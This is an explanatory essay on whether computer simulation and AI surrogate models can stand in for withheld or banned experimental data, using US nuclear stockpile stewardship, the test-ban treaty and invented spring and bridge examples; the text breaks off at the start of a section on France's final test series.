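# Whether AI simulation can substitute for experimental data that is withheld or banned

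## What simulation needs from experiment

A computer simulation calculates what a physical system will do from equations and measured inputs. Engineers use simulations to design aircraft, forecasters to predict the weather, and weapons laboratories to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Simulations usually replace experiments that would be slow or expensive, but sometimes a government keeps the experimental result secret, a company owns it, or a treaty forbids anyone to obtain it. Whether a simulation can supply the missing result depends largely on measurements, because every simulation of a real system already contains some, and only a measurement can show whether the prediction was right.

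### Withheld and banned data

Withheld data are existing results that the predictor cannot see. They may be secret or commercially held, or an AI developer may have deliberately left them out of a model's training. Whoever has the results can check the predictions against them in a blind test, which compares predictions with results the predictor had not seen.

Banned data do not exist because a law, treaty or rule forbids the experiment that would produce them, so nobody can compare a simulation's prediction with the result. Stockpile stewardship, for example, is the US programme that has assessed nuclear weapons without nuclear explosive tests since the 1990s.

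Scientists can still examine a model when they cannot test its final answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (US National Research Council, 2012) distinguishes two approaches. The "predictive" approach compares the model's output with data from the real process. The "logical" approach examines each part of the model separately, on the reasoning that correct parts, correctly joined, must give a correct whole. The report describes the logical approach as the only option where no data on the real process exist, and gives parts of the nuclear stockpile problem as an example.

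The committee also showed how much the result can then depend on an assumption. In its example, a system of 15 components fails if any one of them fails, and each component's chance of failure lies between 0.002 and 0.007. The system's chance of failure is 0.03 if every component is at its best and 0.10 if every component is at its worst. If the analyst uses the same component data but assumes that the 15 values vary independently and evenly across their range, the 95 percent interval runs only from 0.060 to 0.070.

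### Where measurements enter a simulation

A simulation first needs measurements as inputs. To simulate heat flowing through a wall, for example, you need the wall's conductivity and its starting temperature. Theory can supply some of these inputs, but how many depends on the subject. *Simulations help drive innovation, but real-world data still key for nuclear*, an older Reuters Events article on reactor design, reports that experts could predict how neutrons move through a reactor with high confidence, and how coolant flows with less. Hussein Khalil of Argonne National Laboratory said the behaviour of fuels and materials was the hardest to calculate from basic theory. Kemal Pasamehmetoglu of Idaho National Laboratory argued that simulations add to the value of a test reactor's data but cannot replace the reactor. He had an interest in saying so, since he directed a test reactor project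 that had just lost its funding, but Khalil's point about materials gives the argument a physical basis.

The next use is calibration, which means adjusting a model's free parameters until it matches known measurements. Some of these parameters stand for real quantities, such as the sensitivity of the climate to warming influences. Others are tuning knobs with no physical meaning. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, set out why the difference matters. Statisticians commonly write a measurement as a sum:

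measurement = simulation(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment, θ for the parameters, and the discrepancy for whatever the simulation gets wrong even with the correct parameters. Unless the discrepancy is restricted, an analyst can pick any value of θ and find a discrepancy that makes the sum fit the data. A close match therefore does not prove that θ has its true physical value, and a wrong θ can lead to wrong predictions when the conditions change.

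Li and Xiong got around this by assuming that the discrepancy averages out to a fixed amount over chosen parts of the measured range. They set that amount to zero if nothing better is known. With this assumption and further constraints, their model predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to high temperatures far beyond the range of its training data, and it did so better than existing methods. So extrapolation can work after calibration if the added assumption is close to true.

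Validation, finally, checks a model against measurements that were not used to build or adjust it. Verification checks only whether the program solves its equations correctly, so it needs no experiment. The National Research Council's committee held that simply calling a model "validated" is unjustified. The claim has to specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy achieved and the range of conditions. A model might predict the average stress in a part accurately but be inaccurate for the maximum stress, which is what breaks the part.

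### How AI models differ

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation. *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could hasten scientific discoveries*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a surrogate that took a fraction of a second to produce nearly the same results as a laser fusion simulator that took half an hour. The laboratory's scientists did not yet fully understand why the simulator's results differed from those of real experiments. A surrogate that accurately reproduces the simulator's output will also reproduce those differences.

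In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) trained networks only on the output of a coarse numerical solver and found that, in some conditions, the networks came closer than the solver to a more exact solution. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) is therefore slightly too strong in making it an axiom that a surrogate is always less faithful to reality than the model behind it, on the grounds that the surrogate adds no information. But the coarse and exact solutions in that study came from the same equations. The networks reduced numerical errors, and nothing in the result suggests that they could restore a physical effect missing from the equations.

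More often, a surrogate adds its own errors to the ones it inherits. Chemists use machine-learning models to imitate quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms, and those calculations are already approximate. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared such models with measurements of minerals and found that the models' densities were off by 5.2 percent on average. The quantum-mechanical calculations had typical errors of 2.5 percent for a subset of ten minerals.

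One remedy is to calibrate models against measurements. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained models on several versions of the quantum calculation and then weighted them to agree with experimental data on 222 molecules and 44 solids. In simulations of liquids, which were not used in the calibration, the combined model matched experiment as well as the best of the quantum methods and gave a usable estimate of its error.

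Other AI models learn directly from measurements. They don't inherit a simulator's mistakes, but they have no equations to rely on when conditions fall outside the range of their data. AI weather models are a mixed case. Most of them learn from records that combine past observations with the output of a conventional weather simulation, so they can pick up that simulation's errors. A straight line drawn through a few readings is the simplest model that learns from measurements alone, and it too can fail outside the range of those readings.

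### A spring beyond its measured range

Interpolation means predicting cases that lie among those already measured. Extrapolation means predicting cases that lie outside their range. Suppose an experimenter hangs weights on a metal spring, records how far it stretches at loads up to 100 newtons, and fits a straight line. (The numbers are invented.)

| Load (newtons) | Measured stretch (mm) | Straight line (mm) | Difference (mm) |
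|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.04 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 8.02 | −0.12 |
| 60 | 12.1 | 12.00 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 15.9 | 15.98 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 19.96 | 0.04 |
| 150 (not used in the fit) | 41 | 29.9 | 11 |

The line is stretch = 0.06 + 0.199 × load, and it comes within 0.12 mm of all five readings. Its R², a common score on which 1 means a perfect fit, is 0.9998. For a load of 70 newtons it predicts a stretch of 14.0 mm, which a new measurement would confirm. The line therefore passes this test of interpolation, which is a fair form of validation.

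At 150 newtons the line predicts a stretch of 29.9 mm, but the spring stretches 41 mm. That error is about ninety times the largest error in the fit. Somewhere above 100 newtons, say at 120, the metal passed its elastic limit, the stress beyond which it no longer returns to its original shape. When the experimenter removes the weight, the spring stays about 11 mm longer than before.

The five readings gave no sign of this, because a spring with a limit of 120 newtons would have produced the same readings up to 100 newtons as one with a limit of 1,000. Ten thousand more readings below 100 newtons would have determined the slope more precisely without making the prediction at 150 any more accurate.

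Real metals often depart from the line more gradually. An exercise in *Elasticity and Plasticity*, a physics textbook chapter hosted by the University of Central Florida, lists pointer readings for a loaded wire. A straight line fits each of the five readings from 15 to 55 newtons to within 0.007 mm. At 85 newtons, the same line underestimates the reading by about a quarter of a millimetre, more than thirty times its largest error on those five readings.

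Much larger models fail in the same way. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) trained a network to replace part of a physical simulation, and it reached an R² of 0.98 for one quantity on held-back data. A network with that score crashed the live simulation within two steps. The held-back data came from the same single run as the training data, so they contained near-copies of it. On a new run at full resolution, the score for changes in energy fell to between 0.06 and 0.32. When the researchers added training data at a second resolution and tested the network on denser conditions, it did worse.

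Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, measured the effect more broadly. They trained five designs of general-purpose physics model on simulated waves, flows and chemical reactions, then tested them on sequences that changed faster or slower from one frame to the next than any in training. Errors averaged 4.8 times their level under the trained conditions, but the median was 1.9 times, because a minority of very bad cases, many of them waves, pulled the average up. More complex training data lowered the errors only slightly, and larger models did worse than small ones in a quarter of the comparisons.

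In the same experiment, errors also averaged about 2.6 times the trained level in tests that combined conditions that were each within the trained range but had never occurred together. This suggests that interpolation is not always safe, a problem the National Research Council's committee had anticipated. It is easy to see where the data end with one variable, such as the load on a spring, but with dozens of variables, a finite set of measurements encloses so little of the space of possible cases that virtually any new case lies outside it.

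### What knowing the physics adds

An engineer who knows how metals behave would not trust the straight line at 150 newtons, because every metal has an elastic limit. The engineer can use the spring's shape to calculate how much stress a given load puts on the wire, but cannot determine this particular wire's limit from the five readings. The limit varies with the alloy and how it was treated. For example, annealing, which means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly, can halve the strength of copper.

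The engineer therefore knows from physics to measure the elastic limit of the wire. A test on a short offcut of the same wire is enough, so there is no need to load the spring to 150 newtons. Even if a rule banned loading springs above 100 newtons, this test would be permitted and could show that the straight line would fail. To predict the actual 41 mm, the engineer would also need to know how the wire stretches past that limit, which the same kind of test can record.

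If the engineer skipped the test and calculated the spring's limit from the behaviour of atoms, the result could be much too high. In *Explanation of the discrepancy between the measured and atomistically calculated yield stresses*, Gröger and Vitek studied a class of metals at low temperatures for which such calculations gave stresses two to three times higher than experiments did. They attributed the discrepancy to groups of defects in the crystal pushing on one another, which the calculations had left out by treating each moving defect on its own. Without the experiments, the discrepancy would not have been found. An error of that size would put the spring's limit at 240 to 360 newtons instead of 120, and a load of 150 newtons would look safe.

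Good equations can still support predictions well beyond the data. The National Research Council's committee gave the example of predicting how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, using measured drop times for a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres. One model includes air resistance. Another includes only gravity, plus a correction fitted to the measured times. The corrected model fits the known drops well, but it omits the steady top speed that real falling balls reach, so its predictions become suspect as the height grows. The model with air resistance has the right form for longer falls, but it has not been tested on a softball, whose surface differs from that of the other balls. The committee said that how to account for this remains an open question.

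Even a fitted correction sometimes works beyond the data it was fitted to. In a case the committee reviewed, analysts compared a computer model of a car's suspension with test drives over a pothole and estimated the model's error. They assumed the model would have the same error for a new vehicle of similar design and corrected its predictions accordingly. When drivers later took the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions proved considerably more accurate than the uncorrected ones. Such a correction can fail when a physical effect that hardly matters in the measured range becomes dominant outside it, as permanent deformation does in the spring.

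### Four questions for each case

Cases as different as warheads, weather and proteins become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

What was known? This covers the equations as well as the data, and how close the data came to the case in question.

Researchers may be able to get a missing material property from another, permitted experiment, but they usually cannot replace a missing test of the whole system this way.

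What exactly did people predict? Forecasting that a spring will deform permanently at 150 newtons is easier than forecasting by how many millimetres.

The cases differ most in how the simulation was checked. The US National Weather Service finds out every day whether the previous day's forecast was right. From a year of these comparisons, the National Research Council's committee could state that 90 percent of next-day high temperatures in one Oklahoma city fell within 6°F of the forecast. When data are withheld, there may be a single blind test, or a comparison that only the data's owner sees. If the data are banned, modelers have to check the parts of the simulation separately and reason about how they fit together.

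## American nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). It has carried out none since. Its warheads have aged and its laboratories have replaced some of their parts, so the weapons in service differ a little more each year from the ones it tested. Under stockpile stewardship, the laboratories judge whether these weapons would still work.

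### How explosive testing stopped

Treaties of 1963 and 1974 had already moved American tests underground and capped their size. In 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which imposed a temporary moratorium and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country held one after that date. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, and Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in the defence act for fiscal year 1994 (Department of Energy, 2017). Clinton also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, so the American halt is a policy that a president can change.

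The policy's limit, known as zero yield, rules out any experiment that starts a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start such a reaction, are still allowed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, had done 34 of these by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

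### The yearly assessment

Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) must tell the President and Congress whether the weapons in the stockpile remain safe and reliable. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for using the weapons, makes a separate assessment. All four must also say whether any problem requires an explosive test.

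*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) describes how they reach their answers. George Miller directed Lawrence Livermore from 2006 to 2012 and helped create the programme, so he knows the process well and has a stake in its reputation.

The work starts with surveillance, which means examining weapons and parts from the stockpile for defects and signs of age. Scientists can often measure the effects of ageing without a nuclear explosion. According to Miller, they measure some directly, study others in scaled-down experiments, and compare old samples of a material with new ones. They also use the National Ignition Facility, a very large laser at Livermore, to study materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. Such experiments have let modelers replace some hand-adjusted parameters with measured physics.

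The laboratories then compare their simulations with the archive of past tests. Before 1992, modelers had to calibrate a simulation heavily to one test before extrapolating from it, and two tests in the same family of designs often needed different calibrations. Miller reports that today's simulations match all the tests of a broad category of warhead at once, often with little change in calibration. That is much better evidence, because one set of parameters has to fit many results. But the simulations' developers already had the archive, so the comparison isn't a blind test.

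Scientists can still use the archive of past tests to show that a simulation is wrong. In the 1960s Livermore's scientists applied their first two-dimensional simulations to past tests and found that the explosions appeared to violate the law of conservation of energy. They would not have discovered the problem without the recorded results, and solving it took decades of theory, better computing and new experiments.

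Each design team then defends its findings to its director. A team from the rival design laboratory and an internal "red team", which looks for faults, assess the same weapons, and another panel advises Strategic Command. Everyone uses the same data, but Miller says the reviewers do their own calculations and don't just read the design team's.

The assessments are judgements; George Miller writes that they "are not a proof" and never were, even in the years of testing. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told a symposium in December 2025 that the laboratories' scientists have examined the stockpile every year so far and each time concluded that explosive testing is not necessary at this time. The National Institute for Public Policy published the symposium as *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026).

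### Margin and uncertainty in a bridge cable

In every case, George Miller writes, the assessors weigh the uncertainties against the margins to failure. Engineers can express that comparison as a ratio:

ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

The margin is the gap between what a system can do and what it has to do. The uncertainty is how far off the estimates of both might be. In an invented example, engineers estimate that a new suspension bridge cable would break at 1,000 kilonewtons (kN), give or take 100 kN, and that the heaviest load it will ever carry is 700 kN, give or take 50 kN. The margin is 300 kN, the uncertainties add up to 150 kN, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.

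| Condition of the bridge | Strength (kN) | Heaviest load (kN) | Margin (kN) | Uncertainty (kN) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 ± 100 | 700 ± 50 | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| After 30 years | 900 ± 150 | 700 ± 50 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| After 30 years, sample wires tested | 900 ± 50 | 700 ± 50 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| After 30 years, heavy lorries banned | 900 ± 150 | 600 ± 50 | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |

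After thirty years, rust has weakened the cable, and the engineers are less sure how strong it is. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1, the cable might be as weak as 750 kN and the load as heavy as 750 kN, leaving nothing to spare. The engineers can reduce the uncertainty by cutting out a few wires and pulling them until they snap, or increase the margin by banning heavy lorries, without having to load the bridge until it collapses. Stockpile stewardship uses both methods, since experiments reduce the uncertainty and Miller says the laboratories increase the margins at every opportunity.

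The ratio also depends on how the engineers combine the uncertainties. The table adds them, as if both estimates were wrong by the full amount at once. If the engineers assume that the two errors are independent, they can take the square root of 100² + 50², which is about 112. The new cable's ratio then rises from 2.0 to 2.7, although the bridge has not changed. The National Research Council's example of 15 components depended on the same kind of assumption.

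A more serious weakness is that the ratio includes only the uncertainties somebody thought of. Suppose water has collected where the cable enters its concrete anchorage, which nobody has inspected, and has reduced the cable's strength there to 650 kN. The calculated ratio is still 2.0 because the sample wires came from the middle of the span, but the cable will break before the load reaches 700 kN.

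### Schneider and Miller

Mark Schneider is a senior analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and held several Pentagon posts in nuclear and arms control policy. In September 2025 he published *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*. George Miller's paper, which Livermore issued that November as a statement of his personal views, is a reply to it.

In the passages Miller quotes, Schneider warns that American weapons are becoming less reliable after more than 30 years without tests. He calls stewardship "a seriously flawed concept" and says that in most instances it is like putting a new aircraft into service without flying it. He argues that nobody has shown, or can show without tests, that simulation can predict how the weapons would perform in their current state. He also writes that certification "has become a quasi-political exercise" and that vested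 interests have developed at the laboratories.

Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, an article for the same institute, describes a common argument against testing, which holds that computer simulations are now mature enough to make explosions unnecessary. Miller's case relies on experiments, the test archive and expert judgement as well as simulations. His main reply to Schneider is that, with very few exceptions, the laboratories never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way the military meant to use it, and that they ran too few tests to cover the full range of conditions. Experts, he writes, certified the weapons by weighing all the evidence, and the tests were often not the most important part of it.

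A few new nuclear tests would be far too few to establish a weapon's reliability statistically. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of devices work takes 59 successful tests in a row, and showing that at least 99 percent work takes 299. These are the smallest values of n for which rⁿ is no more than 0.05, where r is the share that must work and n is the number tested without a failure. The United States spread its 1,054 tests over many designs and nearly five decades, so it could not have come close to these numbers for each weapon.

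But this arithmetic applies to faults that appear at random in some copies of a device. If every copy shares a fault, one test may be enough to reveal it, and Schneider's best historical evidence concerns shared faults. The United States stopped testing from 1958 to 1961 but added weapons to the stockpile during that time. When testing resumed, a good number of them turned out to have serious defects. Schneider also cites a 1987 Livermore report by George Miller and two co-authors, which found that a third of the weapons fielded after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems.

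Miller now answers that much of this record comes from the early development of the modern stockpile and that such problems are extremely unlikely today. He adds that modern simulations have explained many of the old anomalies. This answer is reasonable for weapons that the laboratories tested and have since changed little, but it is less reassuring for new designs. Miller recalls joining a project in 1974 that used new concepts for which adequate design tools did not yet exist, and the design did not perform as expected.

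The disagreement is largely about how much today's weapons differ from the tested ones. Miller says stewardship is valid as long as changes stay well grounded in past test data and the margins are sufficient. In terms of the spring example, he is defending something close to interpolation. He writes that refurbished warheads are no more new than "a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet", which fits most of the present stockpile better than Schneider's comparison to an untested aircraft.

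Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official, was less comfortable at the December symposium. He said that refurbishment had changed the weapons significantly, and that those now deployed differ from the versions the laboratories certified with tests. He recalled that people at the laboratories used to say in the early 1990s that there is no such thing as a small change to a nuclear warhead. Miller acknowledges that the programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones, although he places them within a well-tested range. The limits of that range are a matter of expert judgement. Because a design has so many variables, it can be close to its predecessors in size and purpose and still combine features that were never tested together.

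The archive has limits too. Scheber pointed out that most of the tests explored new ideas and were not meant to supply data for checking simulations of existing weapons. Testing then ended abruptly, before the laboratories could run tests designed to check the simulations that would replace them. Miller concedes part of this, writing that no single approach to simulation can yet describe the whole test record, although the laboratories have moved from matching the history of one design to matching broad categories. If different categories still need different treatment, the simulations must omit some of the physics or only approximate it. An outsider can't tell whether that affects any weapon now in service.

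Schneider is right on the narrow question of validation. Miller agrees that nobody has exploded a stockpiled weapon in its current aged condition. Scientists check the effects of age one at a time and reason about the whole weapon, the "logical" approach the National Research Council described. Like the ratio for the bridge cable, this approach works only if the list of effects is complete.

Schneider's charge of politics is harder to judge. Miller replies that rival teams attack every assumption and that, in his experience, every step was extremely intense. The most specific public evidence of political pressure comes from Franklin Miller, who now opposes testing. He said at the symposium that in the 1990s the laboratory directors supported a treaty that would allow extremely small tests, but gave in when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened massive budget cuts. This is one participant's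 recollection, and it concerns a treaty rather than a yearly assessment of the weapons, but it suggests that people whose budgets depend on a department may not be fully independent of it. Franklin Miller nevertheless accepts the assessments and said he would keep opposing tests until an assessment concluded that they were needed.

The two men also disagree about cost. Schneider claims that a year's operating budget for the Livermore laser would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile. George Miller puts that budget at about $400 million and the cost of the 1985 testing programme at $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. He says a return to testing would wreck the research programme that now supports the assessments. But the 1985 figure covered a full programme of tests, and Schneider's argument depends on the cost of only a few.

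Miller's greatest worry about the laboratories is overconfidence. He asks whether the people making the judgements understand what they know and what they don't. He thinks a few demonstration tests would not help, because they would probably work and might make people more confident still. He grants that a large programme of difficult tests, in which designers were allowed to fail, would deal with overconfidence, but he considers it unnecessary and not worth the cost. But experts usually find out that they were overconfident when a result surprises them, and the laboratories have given up the experiment that could surprise them most. Other experiments can provide some of those surprises, including laser fusion, which Miller cites as a success for the stewardship approach.

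In March 1992 Miller told Congress that it would be "imprudent" to commit the country to further limits on testing. He says he changed his mind after watching how the laboratories used the old test data with better computers and experiments. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because it is secret. Scheber said he had not had access to details of warhead reliability for a number of years.

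Miller proposes a thorough external review with access to all the data, and says the last one was in 1999. That year, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile, which Congress had created, examined whether the country could remain confident in its weapons without resuming underground tests. A new review would need better access than some official watchdogs get now. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that a federal safety board was refused unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work at the Nevada nuclear site. The board deals with safety, not warhead performance, but its complaint to Congress suggests how closely the government holds such information.

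### What the laboratories use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out the laboratories' plans. People from all three laboratories and NNSA wrote it, and NNSA released it in March 2024.

One use of AI is to speed up simulations. Ahrens and colleagues report surrogate models that run up to a thousand times faster than the simulations they imitate, with a limited loss of accuracy. Designers can then explore many options that would have taken too much computing time. In the bridge example, a fast surrogate would let engineers try thousands of patterns of rust and traffic and see which ones endanger the cable. It could also help them choose which wires to cut out and test. It couldn't measure how rusty the cable is, so the ± 150 kN in the table would stay until somebody tested the wires.

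The shortage of data is a harder problem. Complex machine-learning models typically need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, according to the strategy, and NNSA has relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. Even if each of the 1,054 American tests provided a usable example, the total would be only about a tenth of the low end of that range.

Ahrens and colleagues therefore want to add simulated data to the measurements, combine several kinds of data, and build known physics into the models. For subjects such as materials, where the data resemble published science, they suggest starting from models trained on open results. All of these methods could make a small number of measurements more useful. But the simulated data also introduce the simulation's errors, as they do in any surrogate.

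Some other planned uses depend on new measurements. Software could screen parts for defects, much as AI helps doctors read medical scans, or compare inspection data with a detailed computer model of the same component. Language models trained on classified documents are also expected to help find the causes of defects more quickly.

None of these plans uses AI to replace experimental data. Ahrens and colleagues write that simulated data will be needed to "augment" existing data sets. They come closest to proposing replacement when they write that AI could help to reduce the design margins in environmental specifications "prior to experimental data being available". These specifications set out the conditions, such as heat and vibration, that equipment has to withstand. The laboratories would then temporarily rely on a prediction instead of a measurement and accept a smaller margin because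 of it, whereas Miller wants margins as large as possible. Ahrens and colleagues are also cautious about trusting AI in general, and would confine it to validated solutions or keep a person involved in high-consequence decisions until researchers have settled how to judge its reliability.

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, was more enthusiastic when he asked Congress for money in April 2026. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), he said that the agency would use its supercomputers for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that combines AI with advanced computing. He expected it to speed up the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs. But his budget does not suggest that computing is about to displace experiments. He asked for $910 million for simulation and computing, and about $2.4 billion for laser fusion and the programme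 that runs experiments on the stockpile. Part of the $2.4 billion would go towards two new facilities for subcritical experiments in Nevada.

Officials say the stewardship programme as a whole can replace explosive tests. A nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the stewardship programme's research and computing tools make it possible to develop the future stockpile without underground explosions. This claim goes further than saying existing weapons still work, because a future stockpile may include new designs.

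Williams's plans make that difference important. He told Congress that NNSA would no longer be solely a scientific stewardship organisation, and that it intended to demonstrate "novel systems" within two years and deliver them to the military within another two. A novel weapon system can still carry a nuclear design close to a tested one. If the nuclear designs also become more novel, the test data that Miller's argument depends on will apply less well to them, and a faster surrogate will not fix that.

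### US policy in late 2026

By the end of November 2026 the United States had announced no new explosive test, but the government no longer treated the moratorium as settled. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of War does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions".

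The President's stated reason was other countries' testing, not a fault in American weapons. Vice President Vance did say that an arsenal sometimes needs a test to make sure it works properly. But the yearly certification had come only a few weeks before the announcement. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) remarked that a radical change since then would have been a big surprise, especially to the laboratory directors. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against a yearly United Nations resolution supporting the moratorium and the CTBT. The Arms Control Association, which favours the treaty, says the United States had never done this before.

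Later statements went further than Wright's. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a congressional hearing that secret Chinese and Russian tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". China and Russia deny the tests. According to Republic World (2026), DiNanno said the government had not made a decision, but he did not rule out underground explosions.

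US law would not stop new nuclear tests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 would allow a return to underground testing because North Korea had tested since 1996. But the 1992 law already made an exception if another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so since it took effect.

Preparing a test would take longer than the word "immediately" in Trump's announcement suggests. The official goal is to be ready within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, and the Congressional Research Service notes that safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than the technical work. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. In 2022, the Biden administration set the 36-month requirement for a test of a stockpiled weapon with limited instruments. Such a test could show other countries that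 the United States was willing to resume testing, but it would provide less data for the simulations than a fully instrumented one.

In practice the government has kept to non-nuclear experiments. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a kind of concealed test that American officials accuse China of conducting. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported the following week that the administration was also pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

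## The test ban and countries with few tests

The CTBT would legally require every country that joins to stop testing, which the United States now does only as a matter of policy. A nuclear state would keep its weapons, scientists and computers but give up nuclear test explosions, on the theory that governments will not develop or depend on new weapons they cannot test. Because simulations need measurements, such a ban should be hardest on states that had collected little test data before it began. France and India both tested weapons in the 1990s and gave computer simulation as one of the reasons.

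### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves legal

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bars each member from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The ban covers underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty had left legal, and explosions for civil purposes, which China tried to keep legal during much of the negotiations.

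The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the US government's analysis of the text, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, American negotiators thought a technical definition unnecessary and likely to cause problems. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American zero-yield policy sets the same limit. The United States had at first wanted an exception for very small nuclear yields. The French senator Jean Faure (1995), in *Défense nucléaire, espace et services communs*, records that France came out for a complete ban on 10 August 1995 and that President Clinton did the same the next day.

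The test ban prohibits only nuclear explosions. According to the American analysis, computer modelling, laser fusion, materials research and subcritical experiments are all legal. So is any other non-explosive work a state needs to maintain its stockpile, including designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons. Preparing a test is also legal. The negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as too hard to define and too costly to verify, and the United States wanted to be able to resume testing if it withdrew from the treaty.

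### Why the treaty is not in force

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the CTBT on 10 September 1996, and 188 countries have signed it. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 listed countries, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*.

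Pakistan insisted on this demanding rule. Its ambassador argued in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996) that if one of the eight nuclear-capable states kept a right to test, the other seven would too. India saw the rule as an attempt to bind it against its will. Its foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, told parliament in *Statement re* (1996) that the clause appeared only after India announced it would not accept the draft. India then blocked the treaty in the Geneva conference, which decides by consensus, and the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which votes.

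Until the treaty is in force, no member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site. John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, predicted in Geneva that the treaty would create "a powerful norm" even before it took effect. He was mostly right. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly carried out nuclear explosions since 1996.

### How many tests each country has

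The Arms Control Association publishes the most widely used counts.

| Country | Tests | First and last | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945–1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1949–1990 | Ratified, then revoked |
| France | 210 | 1960–1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 1952–1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1964–1996 | Signed, not ratified |
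| North Korea | 6 | 2006–2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1974–1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

The United States and the Soviet Union account for 85 percent of the 2,056 tests. The official American total of 1,054 is higher than the one in the table because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain, which the Association counts as British. Counting rules affect the totals for the newer nuclear states even more. Our World in Data's *Number of nuclear weapons tests* counts simultaneous explosions as one test, so India's three tests involved six devices. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, has never declared a test.

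These numbers are only a rough guide to how much useful data a country has, because most tests, at least in the American archive, were not designed to check simulations. Still, French officials used the counts to argue that a ban would affect countries unequally. Faure told the Senate that the United States and Russia had learned more about how their weapons work because they had tested far more often. In *France's last few tests*, published in The Independent, France's ambassador in London similarly argued that the most heavily armed powers could manage without further tests but France could not yet. Both men were defending an unpopular decision to test, but the table supports their point about the numbers.

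### France's last series

President Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992. By then France had carried out 204 tests, according to the official table in the CEA's *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026). The military division of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, is responsible for the country's warheads.

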